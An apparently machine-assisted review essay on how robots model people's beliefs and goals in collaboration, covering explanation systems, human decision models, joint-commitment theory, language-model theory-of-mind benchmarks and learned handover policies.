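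The process starts when the user asks why the robot can't do something, such as grasp "the greenish cup". A language model picks out the object and the action in the question. It then searches the robot's own data for the source of the disagreement, in this order:

1. Is this a kind of object that the robot knows?
2. Can the robot in fact do this now, so that there is no disagreement?
3. Has the robot located the object in the current scene?
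4. Does the action have an unmet precondition, such as an open microwave door, or has the robot never learned the action?

The robot explains what it finds, and the user can object. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software overwrites the robot's belief. If the robot hasn't spotted the cup, a model that interprets camera images can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. The designer doesn't have to write a full model of the user, because the user's question shows what they expect.

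Besch and colleagues tried the system on the real robot in two sequences, with the experimenters themselves as users, and it answered every question correctly. They then tested it on 40 recorded episodes with a digital twin, a software copy of the robot. It ran three times on each:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Explaining that the robot hasn't located an object | 100% |
| Explaining an unmet precondition | 78.8% |
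| The same, with a dictionary of unusual names | 92.4% |
| Suggesting how to recover | 78.1% |

The dictionary helped because the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an Ikea bag. An author and a language model both graded the answers, and their grades agreed closely. But the same model had written the answers, so this agreement is less reassuring than it would be with an outside grader.

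These figures measure whether the explanations are correct, not whether they help anyone. Besch and colleagues say a user study should come next. It could usefully include users who are wrong, because the robot adopts the user's version when they object. Hellou's participants were rarely willing to doubt their own memory, so a mistaken user could easily make the robot give up a true belief. The system also explains only when asked. That works when an arm doesn't move, but a cook who thinks the water is unsalted has no reason to ask.

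### Better beliefs or just better communication?

With the settings side by side, the evidence from people looks thin, and little of it is about performance:

| Work | Setting | People | What they did | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Physical robot | 21 | Not reported | Newer robots better overall, but not on speech |
| Hellou and colleagues | Physical robot | 98 | 8 of 50 accepted a correction | No difference in trust or perceived understanding |
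| Hsu and colleagues | Virtual reality | Expert users | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hsu and colleagues | Screen | 27 | Fewer interruptions in one kitchen of two | Some found the robot confusing |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Screen | 110 | Not reported | More transparency and perceived theory of mind |
| Besch and colleagues | Physical robot and digital twin | Experimenters only | Not measured | Not measured |
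| Zhang and Williams | Simulation | None | – | – |

None of these studies reports how long people took to finish the task. The only direct count of people's wasted effort is the number of interruptions in Hsu's two kitchens. The online study and the Pepper study had conflicting results on perceived understanding. The online participants may have rated the robot more generously because they mostly had to watch, while Pepper's participants had to decide whether to believe a robot that contradicted their own memory.

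It is also unclear how much of any benefit comes from modelling beliefs. A robot that models beliefs usually communicates more, or at better moments, and people may simply like that. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a sushi-making study by Buehler and colleagues that has the same problem. People recovered from missing information much earlier when the robot helped them, but this was compared with no exchange of information, and a hidden operator controlled the robot.

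In *Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Romeo, McKenna and colleagues (2022) included a more demanding comparison. People worked through a maze online with a neutral robot, one that explained its reasoning in technical terms, or one that talked as if it had a theory of mind. The technical robot is a useful control because it also explains itself. However, the third robot did not actually have a theory of mind, so the study is about how a robot should phrase things, not whether it should keep track of what people know.

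Hsu's screen study comes closest to isolating the effect of the model. Neither robot spoke, both ran the same planner, and they differed only in what they assumed the participant could see. But the field-of-view robot also did more to be visible, and a robot with no model of the participant might have done just as well by always trying to stay in front of them.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing two robots that speak equally often, one that chooses its messages by estimating what the person has missed and one that reports the most recent change. The task would need many changes, only some of which the person had seen, because both robots would say the same thing when two toys swap places in the fog.

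## Tests of the assumptions: are people rational, and are they independent?

HATP/EHDA and its successors assume that a person acts sensibly given their beliefs and follows an agenda separate from the robot's. Experiments on how people choose between options provide evidence about the assumption of rationality. The assumption of independence has had less direct testing. Its main critics are philosophers and psychologists who study how people act together, some of them working with the Toulouse group.

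### Allowing for mistakes

Robots that predict people often use the noisily rational choice rule. Under this rule, a person usually picks the best option but sometimes slips, and costly slips are rarer than cheap ones. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, write the probability of action $a$ as

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\theta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\theta R(a')}},$$

where $R(a)$ is the reward the person can expect from $a$, and $\theta\geq 0$ measures how reliably they choose well. If $\theta$ is zero, every action is equally likely. As $\theta$ grows, the person almost always takes the best one.

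When HATP/EHDA averages over the person's options, it in effect sets $\theta$ to zero. In the earlier invented example, the person's two choices after the robot's action A lead to costs of 4 and 20. If reward is minus the cost and $\theta=0.1$, the probability that the person takes the cheaper option is

$$\frac{e^{-0.4}}{e^{-0.4}+e^{-2}}\approx 0.83.$$

The expected cost of A is then about 6.7, not 12. Suppose the robot's alternative leads to costs of 9 or 11. The averaging planner prefers the alternative because its average cost is 10, which is less than 12, but with a noisily rational person the robot should choose A. If people are noisily rational, the planner will sometimes choose the safer option even though relying on the person has a lower expected cost.

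The rule has to use the rewards as the person sees them. A cook who doesn't know that the water is salted sees nothing wrong with salting it again, so the robot needs to estimate the cook's beliefs before it applies the rule. The rule also can't make a worse option more likely than a better one, because $\theta$ can't be negative. If most people choose the worse of two options, the closest the rule can get is to make both equally likely.

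### A sure 20 points or a shaky 105

Kwon and colleagues looked for situations where most people do choose the worse option. In an online survey, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. They would get a $500 ticket for running a red light, but stopping would make them late and cost them a fine. Most sensibly chose to stop when the light had a 95% chance of turning red, but most also chose to stop when the chance was 5%, even though accelerating then had the higher expected reward. When one option was far better than the other, people picked it in 93% of trials.

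The researchers then had people stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth $0.2\times 105=21$ points on average. Most of the 50 people who answered an online version preferred the stable tower. Ten people at Stanford practised with the real robot ten times, then built one tower with each of two versions of the robot. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials.

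One version of the robot modelled people as noisily rational, so it reached for the cups of the unstable tower and got in their way. The other used prospect theory, a behavioural economics model of how people distort gains, losses and probabilities. With the second version, people finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance (both $p<0.05$). People also felt that the work was more efficient, but their preference for this robot was only marginally significant ($p<0.07$).

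Prospect theory replaces each gain $R$ with a perceived value $R^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is at most 1, so that each extra point counts for less than the one before. It also gives small probabilities too much weight and can count losses more heavily than gains. To see how this changes the prediction, take $\alpha=0.8$ and leave the probabilities alone:

| Tower | Average points | Perceived value |
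|---|---|---|
| Stable | 20 | $20^{0.8}\approx 11.0$ |
| Unstable | 21 | $0.2\times 105^{0.8}\approx 8.3$ |

With these perceived values and $\theta=0.4$, the choice rule gives a 75% chance of the stable tower. The match with the experiment is weak evidence for the model, since two adjustable numbers can easily fit one percentage. The online study has a similar weakness, because Kwon and colleagues scored each model on the choices they had fitted it to, which favours the model with more parameters. A robot that only counted how often people built the stable tower during practice might have done as well.

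Whether these people were irrational is also debatable. In the table, diminishing value alone explains their choice, and economists treat that as ordinary caution. Participants gave up one point on average to avoid an 80% chance of getting nothing, even though the researchers had encouraged them to maximise their points. But the larger mistakes that would cause serious problems for a planner were rare.

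HATP/EHDA gives each action a single outcome, so its task networks cannot represent the risk that a tower collapses. If the designer lists both towers as options, the planner gives them equal weight and underestimates how many people will build the stable one. A robot that waits its turn can recover by following the branch that matches the person's choice, but one that moves at the same time as the person may grab the wrong cup. The problem is worse if the designer leaves out the stable tower because it scores less, since the robot then has no branch for what most people do.

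Kwon and colleagues' studies with people covered only single decisions, though they report a similar advantage in a grid-world experiment with longer sequences. Later work examines what a robot should do once it knows that a person's priorities differ from its own. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) compares a robot that ignores the person's priorities, one that uses them only to predict the person and estimate their trust, and one that adopts them. People trusted the third robot most and agreed with its recommendations significantly more often. People may therefore care less about how well a robot predicts them than about whether it acts on what it has learned about them.

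### Giving in to a robot

People also change their minds because of what a robot does. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) studied this with a table that a person and a robot had to carry out of a room. The robot could face the door, which let its sensors see the exit, or face away from it, which was worse. The table started at a slight angle, which made the worse arrangement look closer. If the partners tried to turn the table in opposite directions, it didn't move.

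The model describes each person with two probabilities. Adaptability, $\alpha$, is the chance that they switch to the robot's plan after a disagreement, and compliance, $c$, is the chance that they switch after a spoken command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in prospect theory.) The robot starts with estimates based on earlier participants and updates them as it observes the person.

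Whether the robot should insist depends on these numbers. In the researchers' simulations, the better arrangement is worth 20, the worse one 15, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. If the robot gives way at once, it gets 15. If it insists for one step and then gives way to anyone who hasn't switched, it can expect

$$0.9\,\big(20\alpha+15(1-\alpha)\big)=13.5+4.5\alpha,$$

which is better than 15 when $\alpha$ is above one third. The same calculation works for a command, with $c$ in place of $\alpha$.

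In the main experiment, 151 people carried the table online by clicking buttons and watching videos. Each worked with one of three robots:

| What the robot could do besides turn the table | Participants who switched to its plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Give a command | 100% |

The command was significantly more effective than either alternative, and trust stayed at the same level as with the silent robot. The claim to know best did not significantly increase switching compared with silence, and the researchers could not show that it preserved trust. One participant said the robot "thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up with 52 people, a more assertive version without "I think" persuaded 90%, which was not significantly more than 79%.

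The participants had little reason to care which way the table faced, so fewer than 100% would probably go along with the robot in a kitchen. Everyone here went along with a robot that could tell them what to do, whereas only 8 of 50 people accepted Pepper's correction about where a ball was. People may find it easier to go along with a robot than to believe it. The 2023 Toulouse planner repairs misunderstandings by stating facts, which may be less persuasive than telling people what to do when they have reason to doubt the robot.

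In HATP/EHDA, the robot's insistence changes neither the person's agenda nor their beliefs about the table, so the modelled person never gives in. The planner therefore accepts an inferior plan that, judging by these results, many real people would have dropped after one disagreement. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, 2017) instead tested a robot that guided adaptable users and gave way to stubborn ones, with people steering the robot by giving it input. Teams performed better than with a robot that strictly followed the user, and trust remained high. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* reports the same pattern for handling objects together and for moving around each other.

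### What the person thinks the robot knows

A robot can know exactly what its partner believes about the task and still misjudge them, because the partner may be wrong about the robot. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes "proactive" agents, which model other people's goals and knowledge, from "social" agents, which also model how others see them. In its example, two search-and-rescue teams learn of a third area that needs searching. The person on each team is busy and assumes the other will search it. Neither is wrong about the building, but the area will go unsearched unless a robot notices that they are wrong about each other.

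*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) tested whether such second-order reasoning helps. Participants taught a software agent a rule for sorting cards into two bins, for example red cards in one, blue cards in the other, and green cards in either. They placed one card at a time, and the agent commented on what it had worked out.

People teaching this rule tend to keep showing red and blue cards and neglect the cards that would rule out other explanations, such as a rule about shape. They may then believe that the agent has understood when it hasn't. The second-order agent estimated what its teacher thought it knew. When this differed from what it actually knew, it told the teacher which part of the rule they seemed to be teaching, such as that it concerned shape, and named another possibility it hadn't ruled out.

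The analysis covered 30 people, each of whom taught three agents: the second-order agent and two controls. The controls could also make two remarks at once, but only about their own uncertainty. One control did so when the second-order model would have spoken twice, and the other did so at random. After a double remark, participants chose more informative cards with the second-order agent than with either control (both $p<0.003$). They also rated its feedback as more useful. But sessions were no shorter, participants were no more confident that the agent had understood, and many couldn't tell the agents apart.

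The benefit is real but small, and the task was easy enough for people to teach any of the three. The result still casts doubt on the 2024 epistemic planner's idea of holding back the yellow cube so that the person can work out where the red one is. The person has to reason by elimination, which Callaghan's participants tended to neglect. A planner that expects people to reason this way will fail to tell them things they need to know. The 2023 planner has no second-order model, so it can't predict that a cook will keep quiet about an empty cupboard because they assume the robot has already seen it.

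### Driving in convoy

Two drivers who each keep to the right, expecting the other to do so, coordinate without acting together. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast such traffic with a convoy, in which the drivers behave more like a single agent. They argue that people accept the extra effort of a joint activity because it can withstand failures and misunderstandings that would make separate plans fail.

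Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, show how a convoy can break up without a joint commitment. One driver leads and the other follows until the follower knows the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. But the leader could still speed away if he realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, and the follower could pull over to enjoy the scenery if she recognises the road. Even if neither does, a follower with engine trouble may hesitate to stop, in case the leader assumes that she knows the way and drives on.

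Their solution is a weaker kind of goal that lasts after an agent has privately given up the original one. Let $B_x$ mean that agent $x$ believes something, $G_x$ that $x$ wants it, and $M$ that both agents mutually believe it. With $\Diamond p$ for "$p$ will be true at some point" and $\Box\neg p$ for "$p$ will never be true", $x$ has a weak goal $p$ if

$$\begin{aligned}&(\neg B_x\,p\wedge G_x\Diamond p)\\ \vee\ &(B_x\,p\wedge G_x\Diamond M p)\\ \vee\ &(B_x\Box\neg p\wedge G_x\Diamond M\Box\neg p).\end{aligned}$$

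In words, either $x$ is still trying to achieve $p$, or $x$ thinks that $p$ has been achieved or is impossible and wants both agents to know. Two agents are jointly committed to $p$ if they mutually believe that $p$ isn't yet true and that both want it, and go on mutually believing that each has the weak goal until they agree that $p$ is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing. Levesque and colleagues prove that an agent who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible is then committed to telling the other. The proof assumes that the agent won't change their mind, and the theory doesn't cover cases where communication is impossible.

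This duty makes silence informative, which two separate agendas can't do. Suppose a cook has been gone for a while, and 10% of cooks abandon the pasta at this point. If they never mention it, the robot should put the chance that this cook has given up at 10%. If nine out of ten who give up come and say so, the chance after hearing nothing is only

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.1}{0.1\times 0.1+0.9}\approx 1\%.$$

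The robot can then keep the water boiling with much more confidence. HATP/EHDA can list leaving as one of the cook's options, but it gives no reason to expect that a cook who leaves will say so.

Levesque and colleagues also expect partners in a joint commitment to reassure each other with signals such as "Ready" and "Uh-huh", so that neither begins to doubt that they are still working together. The 2023 planner would never produce such signals, because it plans communication only to correct a false belief and models a person who is never in doubt.

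### Making dinner together

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) uses an example close to the pasta task. Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate makes an appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make dessert together. They don't need to know every detail of each other's dishes, but they have to avoid needing the same pan at the same time, and both have to know how they will make the dessert.

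Grosz and Kraus argue that such a plan is more than two individual plans combined. The partners need a recipe that both believe in, though it can be incomplete at first. Each must also intend that the whole dinner succeeds and that the other succeeds with their part. If Dan sees that Kate is about to run out of butter, his commitment to her appetiser gives him a reason to tell her, even though the appetiser isn't his job.

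HATP/EHDA covers half of this, because the robot minimises costs for both agents and so has a reason to help. But the modelled person has only their own agenda and helps only where the designer has written help into it. The planner will therefore underestimate spontaneous help, such as a cook moving a pan out of the robot's way. HATP/EHDA also doesn't require a shared recipe, since the person need not know that the robot has a plan. The original HATP was closer to Grosz and Kraus in this respect, because the robot could present its plan for approval.

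Grosz and Kraus wrote a specification for designers and do not claim to describe human collaboration completely. Psychological experiments provide more direct evidence against independence. *Key Elements for Human-Robot Joint Action* (Clodic, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies in which people predicted the sensory consequences of a partner's actions and automatically monitored the partner's errors as well as their own. In several experiments, people seemed to represent a partner's task almost automatically, even when ignoring it would have helped them. A person working next to a robot may therefore slow down, correct it or copy it for reasons that are not on their own agenda.

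Clodic, Alami and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that can cause problems between partners. Motivational uncertainty is about whether they want the same thing, instrumental uncertainty is about who does what, when and where, and common-ground uncertainty is about whether each knows that the other knows. In their example, a person and a robot stack four blocks and put a pyramid on top. If the robot drops a block on the person's side of the table, the person could put it on the stack or hand it back.

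A policy tree handles this instrumental uncertainty well, because it can contain a branch for each response. It handles motivational uncertainty more crudely, through options such as waiting or leaving and through estimated preferences. The approach is weakest in handling common ground. Two people can rely on a lot of shared background, but someone who meets a robot has little idea what it can see or do. The planner assumes that people in the same room notice the same events, but common ground also requires each to know that the other has noticed.

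### Expecting and being entitled to expect

Philosophers disagree about what makes an action joint. In Clodic and colleagues' summary, Michael Bratman emphasises people's responsiveness to each other's intentions and plans, while Raimo Tuomela points to the values and routines of the group they belong to. Margaret Gilbert argues in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", and that each then has obligations to the other. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, note that most philosophers explain joint action through special states of the agents involved, and seek to explain it through collective goals instead. Their approach may suit robots better because it doesn't require deciding whether a robot can really intend anything.

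Obligation affects what happens when someone lets their partner down. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of expectation. You may expect a friend to order a beer because she always does, and only be surprised if she doesn't. If you expect her to give up her seat to an older passenger, you may feel entitled to object when she stays seated. HATP/EHDA represents only the first kind. If the person does something unlikely, the robot moves to another branch of its plan, and neither party has anything to explain or put right.

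Fernandez Castro and colleagues sketch an alternative for a robot that guides visitors through a museum. The visitor should follow, and the robot should match the visitor's pace. The robot signals these expectations and monitors whether the visitor is following. If the visitor stops, the robot looks back, waits and then asks if everything is all right. If the robot goes too fast and the visitor calls "Wait for me!", it apologises and slows down.

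This framework had not been implemented, but it draws on experience with Rackham, a guide robot that worked in a Toulouse space museum from 2002 to 2005. Rackham established commitments at the start of a tour and then mostly ignored them. Its designers found that visitors lost interest unless the robot kept checking that they were there and showed them that it knew where they were. This was an informal observation, but it supports the prediction that people need reassurance even when they have no false belief.

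### Doing without mind-reading

All these accounts still explain cooperation by what goes on in people's heads. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, questions whether robots should start there. He doesn't dismiss theory of mind, and credits it with major advances, but he expects it to reach a plateau in the social situations it can handle. He attributes three assumptions to it:

- Meaning travels from the inside out, so hidden mental states cause behaviour and a robot has to recover them.
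- Understanding someone requires inference about their mind, and taking part in the interaction isn't necessary.
- Behaviour and its context already contain everything an observer needs to interpret them.

Jung finds these assumptions in the false-belief test itself. The child only watches Sally and Anne and can't ask Sally anything. In everyday life, he argues, people settle what an action means by responding to it. A hand raised in a corridor could be a greeting, and becomes one when the other person waves back. Likewise, people say "thank you" because it is the fitting response to a kind gesture, and a robot doesn't need a model of gratitude to say it.

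He would therefore have robots learn how to enter an interaction, keep it going and repair it when it breaks down. Each action would both move the task forward and propose an interpretation, which the robot would revise if the person didn't respond as expected. In the pasta task, the robot might pick up the salt and hold it over the pot while looking at the cook. A nod or "I've already done that" would settle whether to add it, without the robot first having to work out what the cook believes.

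This works only while the robot and the cook are together. When the cook is in the next room, they cannot interact, but the robot still has to decide whether to add the salt now or wait. Belief tracking is useful because it covers these absences. Jung's objection is stronger once the cook is back, when a glance or a question could replace a long calculation about possible worlds.

Jung's paper is a conceptual argument and includes no experiment. One of his main examples is an autonomous car by Sadigh and colleagues (2016), which learns about other drivers by interacting with them. But that car predicts what drivers will do by assuming they maximise a reward function, which is very close to modelling what they want. Jung notes that such systems are so far limited to particular tasks, such as changing lanes or handing over an object.

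### The planners' reply

The Toulouse group knows this literature well. ANR's *Joint Action for Human Robot Interaction* (2016) describes a four-year project that the group's laboratory led with philosophers and psychologists to model commitment and mutual understanding. In their 2025 slides, Favier and colleagues list joint commitment, duties and signalling among the tools of joint action, but add that "Human and robot are not EQUAL", because the person must stay free to change goals or leave. *Reasoning on Human Beliefs and Decisions and Integrating their Anticipation* still describes people as inherently uncontrollable.

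This is a good answer to Gilbert as a design principle. A person who walks away from a robot hasn't wronged it, and few people would want a robot to reproach them for leaving. The duties can apply to the robot alone. HATP/EHDA's triggers could already represent some of them, for example with a rule that adds "tell the person" to the robot's agenda when the robot detects that the task has become impossible.

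The reply is weaker as a prediction, because people who are free to leave without a word may still usually say something first, and a planner that ignores this throws away useful information. It also conflicts with Levesque and colleagues' definition, under which a joint commitment exists only if both partners believe that each will report success or failure. A robot that always allows for a silent departure doesn't believe this, so it has no joint commitment with the person. The definition does allow partners to end a commitment by agreement, so the designer could avoid the problem by letting people leave whenever they like but expecting them to say so. The robot would still need a plan for those who forget.

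Signals partly answer Jung's objection. The joint-action automaton makes the robot wait for the person's decision and respond to it, which is a simple form of participation. But the designer fixes the meaning of each signal in advance, so the robot always interprets a signal the same way. The robot Jung calls for would have to reconsider what a signal meant if, for instance, the person "passed" and then reached for a cube.

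In *What Is It to Implement a Human-Robot Joint Action?*, Clodic and Alami acknowledge that much remains to be done on common ground. They match each requirement of joint action with software. For example, situation assessment supports joint attention, while task planning and monitoring support shared task representations. In their block-stacking setup, the person wears a helmet and a wrist brace so that the robot can track them, and every block carries printed codes. Even with these aids, Clodic and Alami don't know which cues would show the person that the robot is attending to the same block, or how the robot could tell that the person is really engaged in the task.

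It is also unclear how committed people feel to a robot. The researchers in the ANR project call the general version of this the credibility problem, and suggest that people keep their commitments partly because they need to belong. That motive may extend to a robot someone has worked with for several years, but this seems less likely for one they met ten minutes ago in a laboratory. If people feel no commitment to the robot, treating them as independent does little harm to the planning.

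## Tests of language models and learned policies in place of a hand-written model of the person

A designer who has written a pasta task network for HATP/EHDA has to write a new one if the robot is to help assemble a radio. *Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for collaborative robots in general, noting that hand-built systems can work very well but take expertise to design and don't transfer easily to new tasks.

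Machine learning offers two ways to avoid writing a model of the person by hand. A language model can infer what a person believes and wants from a description or a video, without anyone listing the possibilities first. A policy trained on recordings of collaboration maps camera images directly to arm movements, without representing beliefs explicitly.

### Asking a language model what an observer would think

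Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, used a language model in place of a person watching a robot. In one of their 20 scenarios, the robot has to take a block to a place on its left or right. It picks up the block and steps left, and the model is asked whether an observer could tell where it is going. On questions like this, GPT-4 did about as well as 100 people recruited online.

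The researchers then added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot. The correct answer became "can't say", and GPT-4 gave it in one of 20 scenarios. When 20 people watched a video in which the robot was a blur, 75% answered correctly. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images reported that it couldn't see the robot but still got the question wrong. Verma and colleagues concluded that the model's theory of mind was an illusion.

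The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, because the participants experienced the blur themselves, while the text prompt described the robot's plan and then asked GPT-4 to imagine not having seen it. The failure still matters for a kitchen robot, because a cook in the next room can't see what the robot is doing.

Nobody appears to have rerun these robot scenarios on newer models. The nearest test is by de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote new versions of the alterations with which the psychologist Tomer Ullman had tripped up earlier GPT models in 2023. Of the 14 questions, four depend on picturing the scene:

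| Model | Score on the other ten | Score on the four |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with step-by-step reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 0% |

In one of the four, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. The intended answer seems to be that Adu will see the flower when he walks in, because it is now in plain view.

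Newer models have replaced all of these, so the zeros may be out of date, but the pattern is still informative. The models handled most of the alterations but failed to work out what a person can see from where they are standing. The 2023 Toulouse planner would handle this by labelling the flower's location as observable. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes a similar finding about Ullman's original questions, where many errors came from misunderstanding the physical situation rather than failing to represent beliefs. A robot could work out visibility from its map of the room and leave the rest to the language model.

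### Inferring what someone wants

In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested whether language models can interpret vague requests. In one scenario, a simulated person walks through a grid towards a gem, stops at a red door and asks for the red key. A yellow door further along also blocks the way, so a good helper brings both keys. The test had 20 scenarios, 12 of them with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. Fifty-two students each took the helper's role in ten scenarios.

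In one condition, the models were given nearly the same information as the students, including two solved problems. In the other, they were given seven worked examples with the reasoning written out, plus extra rules.

| Helper | Inferred the right goal | Gave the right plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, same information as the students | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, seven worked examples | 85% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, same information as the students | 60% | 55% |
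| DeepSeek-R1, seven worked examples | 80% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B, same information as the students | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B, seven worked examples | 30% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | 71% |

Saad and colleagues describe the best results as comparable to human performance, which is true only of the models given seven examples. Among these, GPT-4o differed from the students by one scenario out of 20. When the students and the models had the same information, the students did much better. The examples and rules are also hand-written knowledge about the task, though they are much quicker to write than a task network.

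The test covers goals but not false beliefs, because the simulated person never misses anything. It therefore overlaps more with the probabilistic models that predict a cook's next subtask than with the Toulouse planner's belief tracking.

### From answering questions to helping

*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes "literal" theory of mind, the ability to report a partner's beliefs, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that partner. It finds that many open models do well on the first but struggle with the second, even when the partner is very simple.

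*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities on the same tasks. Two or more AI agents share a simulated house. Each can enter only some rooms, knows things the others don't, and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet a bowl belongs in, while only another can reach it. Every task first had to pass a check in which all the agents knew everything, to make sure that failures came from missing knowledge and not from clumsy navigation.

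The benchmark has a standard set and a hard set. A program generated both, starting mostly from tasks that current models had failed, and the hard set used more of these. Each of seven models attempted every task three times. On the hard set, no model completed any task on all three attempts, yet the models correctly answered 45.0% of the questions about what their partners knew. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the models can identify what others know but can't reliably use that information.

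The standard set doesn't support such a clean split:

| Average over the seven models | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, single attempt | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Questions about beliefs answered correctly | 19.1% | 45.0% |

On the standard tasks, the models were as good at completing tasks as at answering questions. Gemini-Flash, the most successful, completed 42.5% of the tasks on a single attempt and answered only 27.5% of the questions. The models did worse at completing tasks than at answering questions only in the set selected most heavily for failures to *complete* tasks, so the selection method probably created part of that gap. The zero rate of three successes in a row is also less striking than it sounds, because if every task were equally hard, a model with the hard set's best single-attempt rate, 8.3%, would achieve this on only about one task in 1,700.

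The causes of the failures are more useful to a robot designer than the totals. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In one, an agent opened a fridge but never told the partners who needed to know. In another, an agent kept asking its partner to act in a room that the partner couldn't enter. An epistemic planner like that of Bolander and colleagues checks for both mistakes, because each step of its plan requires the next agent to know that it can act. But the tests included no such planner and no people.

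In *MindHelper*, a robot watches simulated people at home, including wheelchair users and children, and should step in only when a false belief or an unstated goal is holding someone up. The comparison included nine existing models that interpret images or video, four of which appear here, and MindClaw, a system built for the benchmark:

| System | Stepped in at the right time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
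|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 3.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00% | 86.61% | 2.25% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05% | 94.27% | 0.00% |
| OneThinker | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 14.36% |

The benchmark's main score averages the first two columns. OneThinker scores 50% by never acting, as would any robot that did nothing. Task completion is a better measure, and even MindClaw fails to complete the task about six times in seven.

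MindClaw's lead comes partly from keeping one table of where objects are and another of where each person thinks they are, much like the two lists in the earlier Toulouse planner. Language models fill in the tables. Without the tables, MindClaw's task completion fell from 14.36% to zero, while its headline score fell only from 67.81% to 61.39%. Assuming it stayed silent as reliably as before, it still stepped in at the right time in about 23% of the cases that needed help. It then did the wrong thing, presumably because it no longer had a record of what the person had got wrong.

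*Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (Shaji, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) paired people with language-model agents of this kind in a two-dimensional colour-matching game, where each partner held a tool that the other lacked. The game did not test false beliefs. Participants liked the agents' initiative and the way they talked through their plans, but wanted faster responses. The researchers also counted behaviours such as perspective-taking as signs that an agent had a mental model of its partner. This interpretation is generous, since Juneja's agents could often describe a partner's knowledge and still fail the task.

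### Learning to help from demonstrations

Instead of modelling the person, Xu and colleagues use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. To train it, one person assembled something at a table while another steered the arm by hand to pass tools and parts. After 100 such demonstrations per task, the robot worked without an operator. It inferred from the images which side of a toy chair its partner was working on and fetched the matching screwdriver and bolts. The robot and its partner finished the chair in all ten trials at each of two speeds when the model already had general training in handling objects, but in only half of them when it had been trained only on the chair demonstrations.

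The robot sometimes held out a tool before the person was ready because such models predict movements in chunks, here 16 steps covering 1.6 seconds of the recording. If a chunk starts one second before the operator began a handover, the image shows a person who is still busy, but the last 0.6 seconds of the chunk contain the arm's movement towards them. From such examples, the model learns that a busy person may be about to receive a screwdriver.

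In general, if the handover begins $b$ steps into a chunk and the robot carries out $T_a$ steps before it looks again, it moves too early whenever $T_a>b$. Looking more often reduces the problem but makes the arm jerky. Xu and colleagues instead have the model generate 16 candidate chunks and favour those that end near a waiting position seen in the demonstrations. They also pull the arm gently towards that position. To test this, they had the robot hold a tool for five minutes beside a partner who sat still, eight times per setting:

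| Steps before the robot looks again | Premature handovers, original | Premature handovers, with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

These are averages per trial, and the values behind the 2.8 varied widely. On a longer task, assembling a radio, the 12-step robot made about seven premature handovers in five minutes without steering and none with it, though this comparison had only two trials per version. Steering slowed the robot's reaction to an outstretched hand from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

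Sixteen people then built the radio with two versions of the robot, one that looked again every four steps and one that used 12 steps with steering. They finished significantly faster with the steered robot, which also needed fewer resets. However, it made more small errors, such as needing a second try to grasp a part, and bumped people's hands more often (0.5 times per session, compared with 0.06). Eleven of the 16 preferred the steered robot. Both versions scored below average on a standard usability questionnaire, perhaps because the robot needed a reset about once per session.

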